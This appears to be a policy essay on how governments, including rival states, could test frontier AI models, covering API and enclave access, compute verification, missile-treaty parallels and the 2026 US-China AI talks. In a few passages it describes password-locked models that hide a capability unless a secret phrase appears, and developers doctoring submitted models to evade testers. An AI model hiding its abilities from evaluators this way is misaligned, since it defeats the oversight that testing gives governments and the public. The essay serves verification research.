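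Based on the public record, the US government has had fuller access to Chinese models than to unreleased American ones, but only after that access was available to everyone.

### Why developers keep the weights

Developers worry most about theft. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored hackers among the threats, and a government testing body would be an obvious target for them. The risk also grows with the number of copies. If each holder had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the yearly risk would be 2% with one holder and about 18% with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The companies therefore had a serious argument in 2023 when they said that giving weights to one government would bring requests from many others.

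Developers also worry that competitors will imitate them. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This concern applies to AISI, which tests models from most of the leading developers.

The last worry is misuse. Governments can vet their staff and prosecute leaks, which few private evaluators can do. But they also have intelligence agencies that might want a model for their own operations, and a company that handed over its weights would have no practical way to find out if they were used for this.

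These objections apply mostly to the weights, which a tester who fine-tunes through an API never holds. The developer can log what the tester does and delete the altered model afterwards. It can also use temporary accounts that expire automatically, a safeguard that Charnock and colleagues suggest, drawing on other industries. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell fine-tuning through an API for some models, so much of the infrastructure exists. Testers would need a version without the commercial restrictions, such as the safety mitigations in Anthropic's service.

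Secrecy is the harder problem, because a government could not upload classified weapons data to the developer's machines. Testers also have little time. They may be able to remove refusals quickly, but a serious attempt to raise a model's abilities would take new data and repeated training runs, which would not fit into the week or less that AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Testers could instead work on the developer's premises, where they could examine a model's internals without taking anything away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of an auditing team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They note that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, possible buyers and hackers hired to test their security. On-site testing protects the company's secrets better than the government's, because testers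 would be running secret questions on the company's computers. It would not have helped foreign testers in June 2026, because the US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably have shut out even a British official working in San Francisco.

### How a secure enclave test works

NNSA kept its questions secret by bringing the model into a classified environment, which required Anthropic to trust whoever ran that environment. A secure enclave is meant to remove the need for that trust. A test would go like this:

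1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will load the model, run the test and report the result. Each side reads the program first, looking for any way it could leak that side's secret.
2. A protected area of a computer chip, the enclave, loads the program. The hardware encrypts the memory the program uses, so even the owner of the computer can't read it.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
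4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the program it agreed to. If they match, the developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions and scoring rules, both encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.
5. The program runs the test, releases only what both sides agreed to release, such as a total score, and erases the rest.

The last step provides much of the protection for the weights. If the tester's questions contained a trick for stealing the model, but the program could release only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, each run could leak at most about 6.7 bits of information (log₂ of the 101 possible scores), while a model with a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each contains eight trillion bits.

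The same restriction makes the test less useful, because a tester who gets only a score can't see refusals or the chain of thought. Releasing the full answers fixes this, but then the developer has to accept that the tester could use them to train an imitation of the model. The two sides have to settle this before the test, which is difficult for exploratory red-teaming, where an expert chooses each question after reading the last answer.

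An enclave would be particularly good for fine-tuning, because the government's classified training data could be combined with the company's weights there and neither side would keep the result. The enclave could also record a fingerprint of the weights, so if the company ran its public service on similar hardware, anyone could check that the model on sale was the one the government had tested. At present, testers have to rely on the company's assurance that the two are the same.

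All this is still some way off. The small-scale trial by Anthropic and AISI is evidence that two organisations can run such a test together, but it is a poor guide to how a test of a frontier model would go. According to Charnock and colleagues, the tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. That is awkward when one run of GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest range takes almost two days.

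Both sides would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since anyone who obtained its signing keys could fake the fingerprint. This matters for a government testing an American model on an American chip. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that their two highest levels of assurance, which would rely on much deeper checks than today's, were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They called on the leading companies to start pilots.

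## What the record implies for testing between rival governments

A secure enclave might eventually let two governments that distrust each other test a model together. Until then, a rival's testers would have to rely on the limited kinds of access that developers already give friendly governments. British and American testers have received unreleased models through an API, sometimes in a helpful-only version or with the classifiers off, for a few days to about three months. None is publicly known to have fine-tuned such a model or held its weights. Access could also stop at short notice, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. British ministers later lobbied the White House over subsequent models.

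Suppose two rival governments, such as the United States and China, agreed to limit what their most capable models can do, and each wanted to check that the other was complying. Each government's testers would probably get less access than AISI did. Developers have restricted access mainly because they fear theft, imitation and misuse, and all three are more likely when the tester works for a rival state.

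A treaty inspector would also have to check much that AISI takes on trust, including that the snapshot being tested is close to the model customers will get, that the company isn't keeping the test questions, and that a helpful-only version is as capable as the original. AISI can rely on trust because the company usually wants it to find the model's weaknesses, whereas an inspector would be looking for cheating by the party that supplies the model.

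This inference is weaker than it may sound, because it rests on the access a few American companies gave voluntarily, and a treaty would bind governments that can order companies to give more. The record also offers little evidence of how Chinese developers would treat foreign testers. It is good evidence of what would happen by default, but much weaker evidence of what two determined governments could arrange.

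### An invented limit and an invented model

Every figure in this example is invented, except one running time taken from AISI's tests. Suppose two rival states agree that no model may succeed more than 20% of the time at taking over a simulated company network, even when a skilled user has removed every safeguard. One of them, the host, has a model that such a user could get to succeed 45% of the time. The other state sends testers to check whether the model is within the limit.

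The model's classifiers block 80% of attempts, and the model refuses half of those that get through. When it tries, it succeeds 25% of the time with publicly known tools. The testers' own secret methods would raise that to 35%, and fine-tuning to 45%.

| Form of access | Success rate the testers measure | What the host gives away | What the testers give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 2.5% | Nothing new | Their interest in the task |
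| Unreleased model, classifiers off | 12.5% | The model's existence, rough strength and likely release date | Their test questions |
| The same, with chain of thought | 12.5%, or 25% if they leave out refusals | Also reasoning text that could train an imitation | Their test questions |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | 25% | A working attack tool for the length of the test | Their test questions |
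| The same, with the testers' secret methods | 35% | A better attack tool | Their secret methods, which the host can log |
| Fine-tuning on the host's servers | 45% | An attack tool trained to the testers' design | Their training data as well |
| Weights | 45% | The model, permanently | Nothing, if they run it at home |

Testers who had only the public product, or who had the classifiers off but couldn't see the model's reasoning, would report that the model complied with the limit. With a helpful-only version, they would measure a rate just over the limit, which the host could attribute to chance. For an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 20%, the testers would need more than 400 runs. If each run took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on AISI's hardest range, 400 runs would take about ten weeks with ten running at once. If the measured rate were 45%, the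 testers could show the same thing with 21 runs in less than a week.

So shallow access costs time as well as accuracy, and time is something that even friendly testers have struggled to get.

### What a test hands over

To check a limit on hacking, testers need a model that will hack, so the host has to remove its refusals and classifiers. That gives the testers the capability the agreement is meant to control. At a 25% success rate per attempt, someone who tried 20 times against a real network of similar difficulty would have a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once. A model exactly at the 20% limit would still succeed about 99% of the time over 20 attempts, so even a model that complies with the agreement would be worth stealing, if only for an afternoon's use.

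The host could run the model in a closed environment with no internet connection, as AISI did with Zero Energy. But the testers would normally supply the simulated network, and they could copy a real one. They could then use the test to rehearse an attack on the real network and take home the transcript as a plan. To prevent this, the host would have to inspect the simulated network before the test and control what the testers took home. Those checks would show the host how the testers work and which weaknesses they know about.

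The testers also risk exposing their secrets. A government's best methods for getting a model to break into networks are close to its own methods for breaking into networks. In the example, using them on the host's machines would raise the measured rate from 25% to 35% and teach the host how to attack more effectively. Most governments would use published tools instead. If those tools had produced a rate of 15% instead of 25%, the testers would have approved a model at more than twice the limit.

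These problems get worse if a developer cheats, for example by training a model to fail at hacking unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models like this and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability. A tester who can only send prompts would have to guess the phrase. Charnock and colleagues warn that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding such backdoors, so the testers most likely to be deceived would need the access that developers have been least willing to give.

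Some arrangements would ease the tradeoff between the two sides' interests. The host could run the tests while the foreign testers watched, which would protect the model but let the host decide how much effort to put into the tests. The two governments could fix the test protocol in the treaty, which would avoid an argument over methods each time, but the host would then know exactly which tasks its model needed to fail. They could also borrow an idea from nuclear disarmament research called the information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed.

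### Whether the allies asked for enough

Britain and the United States may have received little access because they asked for little. AISI's chief scientist said in 2024 that the institute had not pushed harder because it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies. Nobody has reported a request for gradients or activations, so nobody knows how a developer would respond to one. For those forms of access, the record shows only the minimum that developers would grant.

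The objection is weaker for weights, which Britain requested in 2023 and the companies refused. AISI also asked for a fine-tuning API in 2024, and no answer is public. Governments have obtained more when they had something to offer. Los Alamos got o3's weights, and the US nuclear security agency got Claude on a classified system. But both belonged to the developer's home government, and both wanted to use the model as well as study it.

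A treaty could change the companies' incentives by making access compulsory. But governments can also be inclined to restrict access, as the United States was when it issued its export directive against foreign nationals in June 2026. To agree to such a treaty, the US government would have to overcome that inclination.

### Missile inspections

Rival governments have accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear missiles before. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases at short notice and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years, each country could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk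 in Russia and at Magna in Utah.

The permanent American team later stationed at the gate of a Soviet missile plant is strong evidence that rivalry alone doesn't rule out access. In the early 1980s, that arrangement would have seemed less likely than a Chinese tester having API access does now.

But the inspectors were checking something much simpler than a success rate. The treaty banned the whole class of missile, so finding a single one after the deadline would have proved a violation, whereas finding an AI model proves nothing until someone has measured what it can do. Inspectors also didn't have to fire the missiles to check them. An owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance equipment before destroying a missile, so inspectors could count weapons without learning how the most sensitive parts worked. Testers can't protect a model's hacking ability in the same way, because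 it has to be present to be measured.

The treaty's end is a closer parallel because the dispute was over a capability limit. The United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres, and Russia denied it. In January 2019 Russian officials displayed the missile's launch container and said that the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. American officials declined to attend because a display on the ground cannot show how far a missile flies. The United States left the treaty that August. The treaty's routine inspections had ended in 2001, but it is hard to see how they would have settled the matter without a test flight.

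The INF precedent is therefore encouraging for agreements that inspectors can check by counting or looking, such as those that cover chips or data centres or ban an activity outright, but it is little help for limits on how well a model performs.

### Evidence other than a worst-case test

The inference also assumes that a government would need worst-case testing, but some agreements would not require it. The government might learn enough from satellite images of data centres, spies, defectors, published research or the other side's own records. It might also notice the results of a violation, as outsiders did with Mythos 5's malicious code in July 2026. None of this evidence measures a success rate, but a government would use all of it when deciding whether to trust a rival.

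Shallow tests could also catch large violations. If the model in the example succeeded 90% of the time with ordinary tools but refused half of the testers' attempts, testers with only the classifiers off would still measure 45% and could prove a violation in about 21 runs. A host that wanted to hide such a model would have to doctor the version it submitted. The hard cases are models near the limit and models whose ability only expert methods bring out. How long a developer's models remain hard cases depends on how fast they improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest range, and GPT-6 Astra, released within months of it, solved every run that finished. If progress is that abrupt, a limited test would miss a violation in one generation of models and catch it in the next, though the earlier model might already be in use by then.

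Some limits apply to conduct rather than ability, such as rules that companies must test every model before release or that no model may control nuclear weapons. Inspectors could look for evidence of that conduct.

A government can test a rival's open-weight models without being granted access. CAISI already tests Chinese models this way. Under its 2025 mandate, which Hurel and colleagues quote, it looks for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. These models fall in the last row of the invented table, where the testers learn the most and reveal nothing.

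China can't test the closed models that lead the field in the United States in the same way, so this kind of verification runs mostly in one direction. It also covers only the models that companies choose to publish. A Chinese laboratory could release a model within the agreed limit and keep a stronger one for itself or its government. If a published model exceeded the limit, testers could prove it, but by then nobody could recall the weights.

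### What inspectors should look at

The recent literature on verification divides over what inspectors should examine: the model, the computing power behind it, or the developer's conduct.

The most confident case for deep access comes from work on auditing companies. Charnock and colleagues think the security risks can probably be managed with measures that other industries already use. Evaluators could probe a model's internals through an API, so that its parameters never left the developer's servers. If evaluators had to work on site, the developer could use document rooms, escorts, background checks and logs of every file they opened. Non-disclosure agreements would address the remaining risks.

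Most of these measures would still work if the testers came from a rival government instead of a private auditor. Missile inspectors also worked under escort. Non-disclosure agreements would not work, because they depend on a court being able to punish an auditor who breaks one, and no court could do the same to a foreign intelligence service. Background checks would be less useful, because the host would be screening people whose job was to report back to a rival government.

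Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditors must take on trust. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Testing between allies can be useful at the lowest level, but verification between rivals needs something close to the highest, which nobody can yet carry out.

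Hurel and colleagues are more cautious about security. They rank risks by how deep the access goes and how sophisticated the outsider is, and they list "weaponisation" as something that could follow from the other risks. Their framework covers private evaluators, but a rival government's inspector with a helpful-only model would rank near the top on both measures. They also adopt the security principle "assume breach", designing a system as if an intruder were already inside, and in a treaty inspection the host would have let the rival's inspectors in.

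Checking computing power avoids many of the problems with access, because inspectors don't need to use the model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and a state can count chips far more easily than it can measure a model's abilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent ways to check how a rival uses its chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Each could catch cheating that the others missed, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

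An earlier paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), proposes a way such monitoring could work. While a model is training, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of its weights. The developer later declares which training run produced the snapshots. Inspectors pick some steps at random, repeat the calculations, and check that they lead from one snapshot to the next. A developer that had used the chips for something else would have trouble producing snapshots that fit. Computing power is easier to inspect than ability, but repeating the calculations requires the weights, so it would have to be done on machines that both governments trust, which is the enclave problem again.

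Chip monitoring would solve one problem that testing can't. In the invented example, the testers could examine only the model that the host submitted, so even full access to that model wouldn't reveal a second one trained in secret. Chip inspectors could at least ask what the rest of the chips had been used for.

The weakness of a computing limit is that the same amount of computing does not always produce the same level of ability. Developers find more efficient training methods, so a model that stays under the limit one year may do what took much more computing the year before. A finished model can also do more when it is allowed more tokens, as GPT-5.5 did when AISI removed its token limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that caps the computing used in a training run,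 instead of measuring ability, and has governments track the chips. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The cap is much easier to inspect than a 20% success rate, but it would also stop companies from training many models that pose no danger, and both governments currently want to train more of them.

Other proposals concern developers' conduct. Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that the US-China dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a rule might require every developer to run agreed tests, keep the results, and hold back a model that failed. Foreign inspectors could then examine records and interview staff without access to the model. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to look at the same kinds of evidence, including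 how a company makes safety decisions and how it uses its computing power. Inspectors would not be able to tell, however, whether a developer had tried to get a good result or had only run the test.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) address the easier question of what research rivals could do together in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They judge joint research by whether it could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They find that research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols may be suitable. Engineers from two rival countries could design a monitoring device or write a testing standard together without either country revealing a model.

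Of these approaches, a mixture fits the access record best. Rivals would monitor chips to find undeclared training, check that developers follow agreed procedures, and use shallow tests to catch gross violations. This would not verify the hypothetical 20% limit with any precision. A government that insisted on such a limit would have to accept uncertainty or wait for better enclaves. It could make verification much easier by negotiating a limit on something that inspectors can see.

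### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to such an agreement, have begun to talk, but so far about much less than it would cover. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks. That left out the hardware that compute verification would have to monitor.

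According to a Chinese Commerce Ministry text reposted in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), the first session of the AI dialogue took place within trade talks held from 20 to 23 September, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in charge. The two sides agreed to meet again by the end of November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House confirmed the dialogue and the channel on 25 September, after Trump and Xi had met in Washington. Its fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), gives the purpose of the dialogue as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives almost the same account, though the Americans call it a dialogue on "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

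Neither announcement mentions testing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Before the summit, Trump said that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that this was China's position too.

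In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come in public to discussing testing between rivals. Such an exchange would mean sharing methods and perhaps standards, which is roughly what Bucknall and colleagues consider safe. Bessent did not say that either country would let the other test its models.

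When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main result on AI concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. This limit on conduct is very important, but each government would find it extremely hard to verify the other's compliance because the evidence lies inside military command systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

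The second session of the China-US dialogue on AI was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. The announcements made before that date give neither side access to the other's models.

The incident channel is more concrete, but most of its details are missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported ten days before the session that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling each other. He said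 they would probably also need some technical staff, who might work from the existing safety institutes.

That last suggestion could connect the channel to testing. If CAISI and a Chinese counterpart handled the alerts, their staff would get to know each other while discussing real failures. The events of July 2026 show how much they would have to settle. AISI waited six days to tell OpenAI what GPT-5.6 Sol had done, even though the two organisations were on good terms. An alert also reveals a little of what a test would. A government that reports that its model broke into a hospital shows a rival that it has a model that can do this. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Testers would face the same problem on a larger scale.

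Other US actions and statements make deeper access seem less likely. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government that stops Chinese customers from renting American chips from abroad is unlikely to let Chinese officials fine-tune an American model on them. Bessent said the same week that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but he also said "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

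China's chip industry complicates the alternative of monitoring computing power. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they may still buy, because they are building their own. Security features in American chips would not help the United States monitor Chinese ones, and Beijing has no reason to trust a monitoring device that Washington designed. Two governments that wanted to verify each other's computing would have to develop the equipment together.

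Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship can support. He thought the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and that this competition complicated any talks on cooperation. He still thought talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

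The former American officials whom Chow interviewed defended the dialogue by saying that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument would worry a Chinese negotiator. Chinese officials can expect the same insight from talks about American models, and each government will want to learn more than it reveals. Under those conditions, an exchange of best practices would probably be limited to methods that are already public. In the invented example, those methods left the testers at 25%, needing more than 400 runs to prove a violation.
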